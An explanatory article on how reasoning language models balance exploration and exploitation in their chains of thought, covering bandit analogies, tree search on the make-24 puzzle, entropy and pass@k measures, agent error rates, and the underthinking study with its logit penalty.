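# Exploration and exploitation in the extended reasoning of language models

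## What do exploration and exploitation mean for a model that reasons in text?

When attempts are limited, exploration means using them on options not yet tried, and exploitation means using them on the option that currently looks best. The terms come from the study of decisions under uncertainty, and researchers now apply them to language models that write long stretches of reasoning before they answer. Such a model can write only a limited amount of text, and at many points it can either start a new approach or continue the current one.

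A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and writes them one at a time, in order. The text it writes while working towards an answer is its chain of thought, or reasoning trace. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The word "reasoning" refers to this intermediate text and, as Raschka (2026) warns in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, does not imply that the model reasons like a human.

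Developers usually produce that behaviour with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the simplest version, they start from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with a set of tests. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An update then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning before the answer, so the chain can contain anything that tends to lead to right answers.

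### The gambler's problem

The trade-off is easiest to see with slot machines, called bandits in this literature. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* describes a gambler with two levers, one that pays out half the time and a new one whose payout is unknown.

Suppose the gambler thinks the new lever is equally likely to be a good one, which pays 80% of the time, or a poor one, which pays 10%. The new lever then pays 45% of the time on average, so the known lever is the better choice if only one pull is left. With 100 pulls left, staying with the known lever brings about 50 rewards. Trying the new lever ten times will almost always reveal which kind it is. If it is good, the gambler stays with it and collects about 80 rewards in all. If it is poor, the gambler gets about one reward from those ten pulls, returns to the known lever and finishes with about 46. Exploring therefore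 averages about 63 rewards, more than the known lever's 50, because the gambler has enough pulls left to use what the first ten reveal.

### Search in a tree

Reasoning in text resembles searching a tree of partial solutions, a problem that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began to study in the 1950s. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a study of how training affects the variety of a model's solutions, includes a puzzle in which the goal is to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, using each number once.

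The first move combines two of the four numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9. There are six pairs and six ways to combine each (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), which makes 36 possible first moves. That leaves three numbers with 18 possible second moves, then two numbers with 6 possible final moves, for a total of 3,888 paths. Opening with 4×7 can lead to 4×7−(9−5) = 24, and opening with 4×9 can lead to 4×9−5−7 = 24. Opening with 9+7 leaves 16, 4 and 5, which can't make 24, although 16+4+5 comes close at 25.

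Breadth is the number of alternatives considered at a decision point, here the number of openings. Depth is the number of consecutive steps along one line. A breadth-first search looks at all the openings before going further with any of them. In practice it grades them and keeps only the best few, so it can still succeed if 4×7 or 4×9 is among those. A depth-first search follows the most promising opening first. If that opening is 9+7, all 108 paths beneath it fail, and the search may try every one before it turns to another opening. With a good evaluation of partial solutions, the search would cut the branch earlier. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a cut as trading exploration for exploitation, since it gives up any solution the branch might have contained.

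A chain of thought is a single line of text, so a model can lay out a tree only by writing its branches one after another. A short chain that explores might run like this:

> 9+7 = 16, leaving 4 and 5. Need 8 more, and 4+5 is 9. Try multiplying. 4×7 = 28, leaving 5 and 9. Or 4×9 = 36, leaving 5 and 7. 36−5−7 = 24.

It considers three openings and contains two thought switches, points where the model leaves one approach for another. The switch away from 4×7 was unnecessary, because 28 had only to lose 4 and 9−5 is 4. Researchers call this underthinking: leaving a promising approach before working it through. A chain that commits to the same opening gets there sooner:

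> 4×7 = 28, leaving 5 and 9. Need to lose 4. 9−5 = 4. So 4×7−(9−5) = 24.

And a chain can commit just as firmly to the dead end:

> 9+7 = 16, leaving 4 and 5. Need 8 more. 16+4+5 = 25. 16+4×5 = 36. 16×5÷4 = 20. 16−4+5 = 17. Try again with 16…

Both committed chains exploit, in the sense that each spends all its tokens on one opening. Their outcomes differ because of the arithmetic, which the model had not yet worked out when it wrote its first few tokens. Whether the dead-end chain explores after its first move depends on what counts as an approach, because it keeps to one opening but finishes four separate expressions.

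### Why the gambler and the reasoner branch for different reasons

The gambler lacks a fact about the world and can learn it only by pulling the lever. The puzzle's numbers and rules are all given, and they already determine that 9+7 fails. An ordinary program can list all 3,888 paths almost instantly. A model tries different paths because it cannot compute every consequence of an opening before it has to write the next token.

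Computer scientists drew this distinction well before reasoning models existed. Programs that played the board game Go were using bandit rules to choose which lines of play to simulate, and Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, objected that this was not a bandit problem. Each pull of a slot machine is a real action that can lose the gambler money, whereas simulating a terrible move takes no more computing time than simulating a brilliant one. Bandit rules therefore lead a program to examine options that currently look poor too rarely. They also don't specify when to stop, because their designers had endless sequences of pulls in mind, whereas a player must eventually stop deliberating and move. *Search as a simple take-the-best heuristic* gives the everyday example of a hungry tourist who looks over several restaurants and then eats at one of them.

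Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, puts the point in general form. When only the final output counts, a computation is worth exactly as much as it improves that output. For a task where an answer is simply right or wrong, the value of one further computation *c*, if the solver answers straight afterwards, is

value(*c*) = E[ max *p*(*a* | result of *c*) ] − max *p*(*a*)

where *p*(*a*) is the solver's current probability that answer *a* is right, each maximum runs over the possible answers, and E is the average over the results *c* might produce. Once the puzzle-solver has written 4×9−5−7 = 24 and checked it, the probability is already 1. Looking into openings that start from 9−5 would be new, and it would be informative about the puzzle, but its value is zero if the task asks for one solution. Tuisov proves that a rule which always picks the most informative computation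 can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the value on offer. Novelty alone, then, is a poor reason to explore.

The formula is limited because it covers only the next step. Writing 4×7 = 28 doesn't settle the answer by itself, so its one-step value may be zero even though it leads to a solution two steps later. Tuisov's full version adds the value of the best later steps, but solving it is generally as hard as solving the original search problem. No model could do that calculation before each sentence, so at best it has learned habits that approximate it.

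Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, still count losses the way a gambler would. They cut a chain into segments, force the model to answer after each one, and add up how far its chance of success falls short of the best achievable at that point. They call the total cumulative regret, a term from bandit theory. In the exploring chain above, a forced answer would be wrong after the 9+7 segment, probably wrong after the bare 4×7, and right after 4×9. Against a comparison model that was right every time, the shortfalls are 1, 1 and 0, a regret of 2. They count this way because the model does not know how many tokens its user will allow, so any segment might be the last. That seems fair when the token budget really can run out without notice. When the model has room to finish, the two early failures waste only the tokens used on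 them.

### One chain, many samples, a whole training run

Papers use the words exploration and exploitation at three levels, often without saying which.

Qu and colleagues define exploration within one chain broadly, to include trying a different strategy, verifying earlier steps, and even writing wrong tokens that help later on. Exploitation is expanding on an approach to which the model has committed. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Era*, a survey of long chains of thought, use "exploration" more narrowly and separate it from reflection, which is going back over earlier steps to check or correct them. The narrower usage is clearer, because checking that 4×7 is 28 doesn't try anything new. In their scheme, a short chain has few steps, each leads only to the next, and none recurs. A long chain can have more steps, branch, and revisit earlier steps.

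Exploration inside a chain depends on checking to be useful. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows this by treating a chain as a series of guesses. If each guess fails independently with probability *p*, and the language model always recognises a correct one, the probability of failure after *k* guesses is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 0.6, the chance of failure falls from 60% with one guess to about 13% with four. If the model cannot tell a right guess from a wrong one, extra guesses help little. The make-24 puzzle suits this kind of search because an expression is quicker to check than to find. Real guesses in one chain are not independent, however, because the model reads its earlier attempts as it writes the next.

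In parallel reasoning, a model answers the same question several times, and a program combines the results or chooses among them. The unit of exploration and exploitation is then a whole chain of reasoning. Sequential reasoning spends the same number of tokens on one long chain. *HyPER* (2026), a method for managing many chains at once, treats widening the set of chains as exploration and improving the quality of those already running as exploitation.

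Over a training run, the terms mean something closer to what they mean for a gambler choosing among slot machines. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) applies the classic definitions to RLVR, where exploration means testing new actions in the hope of finding a better strategy, and exploitation means using actions already known to earn reward. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) instead defines the terms by how an update changes probabilities. An update exploits when it greatly raises the likelihood of correct answers already seen, and explores when it raises that likelihood less, which leaves some probability for other outputs. By that definition, an update can count as exploratory before the model has tried anything new. The comparison to gambling is still imperfect, because a gambler has to pull a lever many times to learn its varying payouts, whereas a checker always scores the same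 answer the same way. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, observe that if learning on one question did not affect the others, a single failure would be enough reason never to try that answer again.

A result at one level does not necessarily hold at another. Training could produce a model that always writes the exploring chain above, word for word. Each chain would consider three openings, but a thousand samples would all be identical. Training could also produce a model that explores only across samples, opening half its chains with 4×7 and half with 4×9 but never switching approach within a chain.

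In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on competition mathematics, Song and colleagues found that exploration during training and variety in the finished model's outputs need not increase together. Rewarding answers that had been rare over the whole training run improved the accuracy of single answers but did not guarantee varied outputs from the finished model. Penalising repeated answers within each batch of samples improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right, without necessarily widening what the model tried during training. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments with small open-weight models, however, the part of the training update that makes failed attempts less likely increased variety both within chains of reasoning and between them.

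### From voting to search inside one chain

The three levels entered the field at different times. In 2022 the standard way to obtain a chain of thought was to give a model a few worked examples to imitate. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains for each question and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method explores only across samples, so it doesn't correct a chain that starts badly, though the other chains may outvote it.

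In 2023, Yao and colleagues tested a method that branches within a solution, with a program outside the model managing the branches. They used GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard make-24 puzzles. The program prompted the model to propose next equations and, separately, to grade each partial result as sure, maybe or impossible, then kept the best five at each of three steps. This solved 74% of the puzzles, while keeping only the best one at each step solved 45%. Ordinary chains of thought solved 4%, and voting over 100 of them solved 9%. At least one of 100 chains was correct on only 49% of the puzzles. About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after the first equation. The puzzle favors tree search because it always takes three steps, and a chain that cannot go back cannot recover from a wrong first step.

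From late 2024, developers trained models to search within a single chain. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 that September, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one was failing. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR that November. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero started from a base model and earned reward only for correct answers in the required format. Over training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains grew longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often, although nobody had shown it examples of either.

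*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes the change as internalising a search that once needed external structures. Chen and colleagues see the change as a gradual merging of earlier techniques, though others see a sudden break. The older methods remained useful. On the same competition, o1 averaged 74% with one sample, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Raschka reports that by July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had five or six effort settings, the highest of which divided the work among four subagents.

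Outsiders' access to a model's reasoning depends on who built the model. OpenAI withheld o1's raw chains of thought and showed users a model-written summary, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chains itself. DeepSeek released its models openly, along with smaller ones trained on their output. Most line-by-line research on reasoning has therefore used DeepSeek's models and other open-weight ones, which are not the strongest available.

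## How is exploration measured in a chain of thought?

Researchers look for exploration in a model's next-token probabilities, its answers over many samples, the text of single chains, and the moves models make in an environment. These sources can give different results even for the two hypothetical puzzle-solvers from the previous section. One always writes the same chain, which tries three openings, and the other starts half its chains with 4×7 and half with 4×9. Suppose the second solver always continues each opening in the same way and always succeeds.

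| Measure | Always writes the three-opening chain | Picks 4×7 or 4×9 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (how evenly the model spreads its next-token probabilities) | 0 at every token | 0.69 at one token, 0 elsewhere |
| pass@1 (ordinary accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Solution coverage over many samples | 25% | 50% |
| Thought switches per chain | 2 | 0 |
| Openings in one chain's search tree | 3 | 1 |

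In the coverage figures, rearrangements such as 4×7+5−9 and 4×7−(9−5) count as the same solution, so the puzzle has four solutions: 4×7−(9−5), 4×9−5−7, 5×(7−4)+9 and 7×(9−5)−4. The choice of measure determines which model counts as exploring more.

### Entropy and forking tokens

Before it writes a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

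where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the logarithm is natural. When one token has all the probability, *H* is 0. When the second model has written "4×" and is equally likely to write "7" or "9", *H* is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5), or 0.69. A split of 99.9% to 0.1% gives only about 0.008.

Most of the tokens in a chain are nearly as certain as that last one. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, answer the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions, and computed the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half had entropy below 0.01. The top fifth had entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. Tokens with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which connect steps or introduce assumptions. Tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings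 and fragments of code or mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues called the high-entropy tokens forking tokens because the chain can go in different directions at those points.

They tested the idea by changing the temperature, a setting that evens out a model's probabilities when raised and sharpens them when lowered. Lowering it only at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at other tokens. Raising it moderately at forking tokens helped, but raising it at other tokens could turn the output into nonsense.

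RLVR normally adjusts the model's probabilities at every token of an attempt. In a second test, Wang and colleagues restricted the adjustment to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For the Qwen3-32B base model, this raised the final score on the 2024 AIME from 55.8% to 63.5%, and on the 2025 AIME from 45.6% to 56.7%. The 14B model gained about five points on each. The 8B model hardly changed, averaging 54.2% instead of 53.7% over six mathematics benchmarks, and it did much worse when trained only on the other 80% of tokens. A trial with Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trend, but its scores were so low that the researchers found it less convincing.

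These experiments are good evidence that a minority of tokens steers the chain, but not that a chain changes approach at a fifth of its tokens. The researchers chose the 20% cut-off, which would give a typical 10,000-token chain about 2,000 forks, far more than the number of approaches anyone would find in it. Entropy also doesn't reflect meaning. An even choice between "So" and "Thus" has an entropy of 0.69, the same as an even choice between 4×7 and 4×9.

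### Why entropy and accuracy come apart

Developers often track average token entropy during RLVR, and many read a steep fall, known as entropy collapse, as a sign that the model has stopped exploring. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) checked whether entropy tracks performance by training Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six variants of RLVR on the same 8,000 problems.

Entropy did not consistently track accuracy. A training variant called GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 48.6% to 61.0% for the 3B model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the 7B model. The best 3B score, 65.4%, came from Clip-Cov, which ended with one of the lowest entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and reached 62.6%.

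Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Average token entropy is a weighted mixture,

*H* = *p*₊*H*₊ + *p*₋*H*₋

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares of chains that succeed and fail, and *H*₊ and *H*₋ are the average entropies within each group. Suppose successful chains average 0.2 and failed ones 0.5. If training raises the success rate from 40% to 80% and changes nothing else, overall entropy falls from 0.38 to 0.26. The model has lost a third of its entropy only by failing less often. Failed chains did have the higher entropy in all 12 of the trained models. When Yu and colleagues compared successes and failures on the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12.

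Falling entropy can also mean that the model now words one solution more uniformly, or has settled on a format for its answers. The loss that matters for exploration is the loss of valid strategies. To isolate it, Yu and colleagues had a model sort valid solutions by strategy, with a human audit, and computed an effective number of strategies:

*N* = exp(*H*(strategies))

Here the probabilities in *H* are the shares of valid solutions that use each strategy. If two strategies are used equally often, *N* = 2. If one accounts for 90% of solutions and the other for 10%, *N* is about 1.4, although a plain count would still be two.

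Every trained model that could be measured lost some breadth, keeping between 84% and almost 100% of the base model's effective number. GTPO kept the least at both sizes. Its models were also the least likely to solve a problem within 64 attempts, so in this case near-zero entropy did go with a real loss, which single-answer accuracy didn't reveal. Each method had only one training run, so small differences between methods may be chance, and all the models came from one family.

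### Counting successes and distinct solutions

A researcher can ignore both probabilities and reasoning text and count how often the final answer is right. To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct, one draws *n* samples, finds that *c* are correct, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain no correct one. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, there are 120 groups of three, of which 56 are entirely wrong, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 49%, and on average it comes out too low. The longer formula is unbiased because any three of the ten samples are themselves a fair draw of three. OpenAI researchers published it in 2021 in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained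 on Code*, and it is now standard. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of code generation, uses 200 samples per problem.

The growth of pass@k with *k* is a better measure of exploration than pass@k at any single *k*. If one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At ten samples, the first model's pass@10 is still 50%, while the second's is 99.9%.

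That growth shows only that some attempts succeed where others fail. Faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number counts as a success, and ten correct samples may all contain the same solution. *Don't Repeat Yourself* therefore also measures how different the passing programs are, by representing each program's structure as a tree and counting the edits needed to turn one tree into another.

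Solution coverage counts the distinct solutions directly:

coverage = distinct valid solutions found / distinct valid solutions known

Coverage is the share of a problem's distinct solutions that a model finds across its responses, though some papers, including *Don't Repeat Yourself*, use the word for pass@k. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) reports coverage and accuracy over 16 responses to make-24 puzzles. On a puzzle with four solutions, a model might get 12 of 16 responses right using only two of the solutions, which gives 75% accuracy and 50% coverage. Another might get only six right but find all four solutions, which gives 38% accuracy and 100% coverage. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) extends the idea to open-ended questions, which have no complete list of answers. It adds up quality scores for the distinct answers and divides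 by the highest total possible for that many answers.

Exploration can be measured as the share of possible solutions that a model finds, but it is usually hard to list them all. A program can do this for a make-24 puzzle, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to prove a theorem. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) collected human write-ups of competition problems, typically three to five for each, and merged by hand those that shared a core plan. On 20 AIME problems, a Qwen2.5 model trained to favour rare solutions recovered the same share of these human methods as the original model on 16 problems and a larger share on the other four. Valid methods that no human had written up would not have counted towards either model's score.

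In mathematics, the reliability of a coverage figure also depends on how reliably solutions are sorted by approach, and wording is a poor guide to whether two solutions are the same. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) measures word overlap and shows that correct solutions to one problem share much of their set-up, notation and answer formatting. The study instead uses a judge model, a language model that labels other models' output, to sort correct solutions by approach. It then pairs sets of equal size, one covering one more approach than the other, to test whether a diversity measure ranks the broader set higher.

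### Counting switches and extracting trees

None of these counts measures what happens inside a single chain. The crudest way to do that is to count words that tend to mark a thought switch, such as "wait" or "alternatively". In the three-opening chain, this method misses both switches, because they begin with "Try multiplying" and "Or". It would also count "Wait, is 4×7 really 28?" as a switch, although that sentence only checks a step within the same approach. Underthinking scores depend on locating switches, so these mistakes affect them too.

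A judge model can use the context instead. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each chain into a tree of partial solutions, then list the order in which the chain visits them. The judge labels each move as a calculation, a verification, or a backtrack, which means returning to an earlier point to try something else. Counting backtracks is close to counting thought switches.

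Zeng and colleagues' jump distance is the average number of links in the tree between one attempted solution and the next. In make-24, each complete expression lies three moves from the start. Two expressions that share their first two moves are therefore two links apart, two that share only the first move are four apart, and two that share no moves are six apart. The dead-end chain in the previous section tried 16+4+5, 16+4×5, 16×5÷4 and 16−4+5. These share only the first move, 9+7, so the chain's jump distance is 4. By this measure, it explored somewhat, but less than a chain that started afresh each time.

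DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta had similar accuracy in Zeng and colleagues' tests, but DeepSeek-R1 tried more solutions and made longer jumps, while a larger share of Grok's attempts were right. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from six such measures whether a chain's answer was correct. It was right for 92% of chains on MATH-500 and 80% on make-24, compared with 69% and 68% for always guessing the more common outcome. The MATH-500 result is less impressive than it looks because the classifier relied mostly on the share of attempts in the chain that were correct, and when a chain contains a single attempt, that share is the outcome itself. On make-24, jump distance was one of the main predictors.

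The reliability of the trees depends on the judge. When people inspected Gemini's trees for MATH-500 chains, they accepted about 80% of first attempts. For make-24, Zeng and colleagues scored similarity as 1 minus the ratio of edits between two trees to the size of the larger tree, so one missing node in a ten-node tree gives 0.9. The average was 0.94 on 82 chains that Gemini had itself written from known trees, which is probably an easier test than real reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the board game four-in-a-row, compared GPT-5 as judge with a human on 140 real traces. The average similarity was 0.96, and 75% of the trees matched exactly. A simple program that searched for board coordinates found 18.1 per trace, while the human found only 6.3 moves under consideration, because models also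 mention squares when they describe the board.

Even a perfect judge can extract only what the model wrote and the developer released. Chen and colleagues excluded 13 of their 27 models from the analysis, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, because the developers provide only summaries of those models' reasoning.

### Scoring an agent's moves

An agent is a model that acts in steps and observes the result of each. Outsiders can study the record of its actions without seeing its reasoning. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that moves around a grid to find and complete tasks. Some tasks have prerequisites, just as cooking tomato pasta requires first finding pasta and sauce. The agent starts without a map or a list of tasks, and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. The tasks have random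 names such as D7UX, so the model cannot guess their order from general knowledge.

Before each move, a program works out which destinations would be useful:

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready to complete | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The final task is ready | The final task | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, no unvisited cells remain | Those tasks | Exploitation error |
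| Other tasks are ready, unvisited cells remain | Both | Both kinds of error |

A move is an error if it brings the agent closer to none of these destinations. Under this rule alone, an agent could pace between two destinations forever, because each move would bring it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore keep a stale score, *S* = *c* + *e* + *n*, for the path since the agent last completed a ready task or entered a new cell. Here *c* counts closed loops, *e* counts each crossing of the same link between cells after the second crossing, and *n* counts each visit to the same cell after the second visit. When there are several destinations, a move that raises *S* is also an error.

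Suppose an agent in the middle of a familiar corridor steps right, back, left and back again. It is now in the middle cell for the third time, so *n* rises from 0 to 1 and the fourth move is an error. A single trip into a dead end and back does not increase *n*. Each final error rate is the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of steps that required that kind of action.

Park and colleagues found that, across 13 models, exploration error predicted success almost perfectly (R² = 0.947, where 1 is a perfect fit), while exploitation error barely predicted it (R² = 0.006). The design makes a gap like this likely, since an agent cannot complete tasks it never finds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but Opus tended to head straight for a known goal, while Gemini kept entering new cells on the way.

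Weaker models wasted many steps. GPT-4.1 completed 63.0% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 51.9%. An instruction to prioritise exploration raised GPT-4.1's completion rate to 80%, according to the project page for *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. A running summary of visited cells, reachable new cells and ready tasks raised it to 92.6%, and raised Flash Lite's to 88.9%. The summary contained only what the agents had already observed, so much of what the metric records as poor exploration was probably a failure to keep track of that information.

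Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found something similar in simulated laboratory work, where an agent must divide a fixed number of noisy measurements between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. Three of the five models used most of their measurements on retests, and one trusted single measurements too readily on one of the test sets. The models that over-tested did fewer retests when they were given a list of untried candidates.

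### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Trees and switch counts treat a chain as a record of a search. It may not be one, because a model does a great deal of computation between tokens that never appears as text. For example, it might settle on 4×9 early, then write out a search that has no effect on its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad quickly followed prominent critiques of AI reasoning, while the scientific interpretation remained unsettled. Successes like these cannot settle the interpretation, because extra tokens give a model more computation whatever the words mean.

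A more direct test is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' four-in-a-row traces and had each model choose its move again. Deleting everything about the originally chosen move changed the decision in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in at most about 1% of turns, so the effect wasn't just due to damaging the text. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' temperature experiment, altering the choice of words at forking tokens altered accuracy.

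The same four-in-a-row experiment also provides evidence for the objection. Two of the three models kept their move in most turns even without the reasoning for it, and passages of reasoning about several moves ahead made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models gave plausible explanations that did not match how they had reached their decisions. The strong version of the objection, that the text has no effect on the answer, looks wrong at least for this game. But only some of the search a model writes down affects its answer, and a reader cannot tell which parts do from the text alone.

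Even if the strong version were true, pass@k and the agent error rates would keep their meaning, because they depend only on answers and actions. Coverage would too, since a written solution is valid or invalid however the model arrived at it. Entropy would still measure the model's uncertainty about its next token, but a fork in the text between two approaches might no longer correspond to a choice between them in the model's computation.

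Switch counts and trees would lose the most, since they would describe only how a model writes. They could still be useful for prediction. Zeng and colleagues sampled three chains per make-24 puzzle from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and kept the one with the greatest jump distance. This solved 82% of the puzzles, compared with 76% for voting among the three answers. The selection didn't use information about which answers were right, and it would work equally well if long jumps were only a by-product of whatever produces a correct answer.

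## Do reasoning models drop good ideas too soon or hold on to bad ones too long?

Picking the chains with the longest jumps helped on make-24, where a chain that stays with a bad opening cannot succeed. The best-known criticism of reasoning models on harder mathematics, however, is that they change approach too often and abandon ideas that would have worked. Other researchers have found that models return to ideas that had already failed. Models do both, sometimes in the same chain, but the evidence that frequent switching causes wrong answers is weaker than the original study suggested.

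### The underthinking study

Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced the term "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (January 2025). They mainly studied two open-weight models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on the hardest level of MATH500, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond.

They divided each chain into thoughts, the stretches between one switch and the next. They first read QwQ's answers and collected expressions that tend to mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Llama-3.3-70B then searched every response for these expressions and classified each as a real change or only stylistic. On average, wrong answers contained 225% more tokens and 418% more thought switches than right ones.

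A model might switch ideas often because it abandons good ones or because it has none. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues checked whether each thought could have led to the answer. Two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output read the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and each gave a confidence score out of 2. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it a 2. By this standard, over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, often an early one.

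The 70% figure depends heavily on the judges' accuracy. In a check on 90 thoughts from AIME answers, the judges wrongly passed about 18% of the incorrect ones. If such errors were independent, a response made up of seven incorrect thoughts would have about a 75% chance (1 − 0.818⁷) of containing at least one that passed, and many responses are longer than that. The errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads a problem once may misread it every time, but they could account for much of the 70%. Seeing the correct answer may also have made the judges too likely to pass vague beginnings.

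### Scoring an abandoned idea

Wang and colleagues' underthinking score is an average over a model's *N* wrong answers:

score = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *F*/*T*)

where *T* is the number of tokens in a wrong answer and *F* is the number up to the end of its first correct thought. If an answer contains no correct thought, *F* equals *T* and the answer adds nothing to the score.

In one example, QwQ was given a problem with two equations in *x* and *y*. In its first thought, it recognised them as ellipses centred at (0,0) and (20,11), which was a workable start. It left that idea after 411 tokens, went through 24 more thoughts, and guessed a wrong answer after 7,681 tokens in total. The score for this answer is 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946. If the model's only other wrong answer contained no correct thought, that answer would score 0, and the overall score would be (0.946 + 0)/2, or 0.473.

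A model can therefore get a low score by never having a good idea. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1, though more accurate than QwQ, had higher, and so worse, scores on MATH500 (65% against 58%) and GPQA (59% against 48%). It scored better than QwQ on AIME (37% against 65%).

The score also doesn't reflect how the model uses its tokens after the good idea. Suppose QwQ had dropped the ellipse idea after 411 tokens and then spent the other 7,270 on a single hopeless approach. Its score would still be 0.946, although it would have switched only once and its main fault would be holding on to a bad idea too long.

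### Making switches less likely

Wang and colleagues then tried to reduce switching without retraining the models. A model computes its next-token probabilities from raw scores, called logits, by taking exponentials and scaling the results to add up to 1. The penalty changes the logits:

1. When a new thought begins, start counting tokens.
2. For the first 600 tokens, subtract 3 from the logit of each word that signals a switch.
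3. After 600 tokens, leave the logits alone.
4. When the model does switch, start the count again.

Subtracting 3 divides a word's odds by *e*³, or about 20. If "alternatively" had a 50% chance of coming next, the subtraction would lower that to about 5%. The model can still switch by using a word that is not on the list, or a listed word that was likely enough before the subtraction.

Wang and colleagues chose the values 3 and 600 by testing combinations on earlier AIME problems, then kept them fixed. Averaged over 32 samples per problem, the results were:

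| Model and test | Switch words per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose every time, but the biggest gain came with the smallest cut in switching. DeepSeek-R1's use of switch words fell by more than half, while its accuracy rose by one point. If switching were the main cause of failure, larger cuts should generally have brought larger gains.

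QwQ's underthinking score on AIME also fell, from 40.6% to 35.8%. But this version of the score counts each right answer as zero, so higher accuracy alone lowers it. Dividing by the share of wrong answers gives about 66% before the penalty and 64% after it, which means that almost as much of the wrong answers' length was wasted as before.

Later tests showed smaller benefits. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, applied the penalty to four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, and the 1.5B and 14B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Average accuracy over three mathematics tests and one programming test rose by 0.05 to 1.75 points, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 62.1% to 58.3%.

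### Preventing only the bad switches

The penalty makes all early switches less likely, including those away from a hopeless approach. Two later methods try to be more selective.

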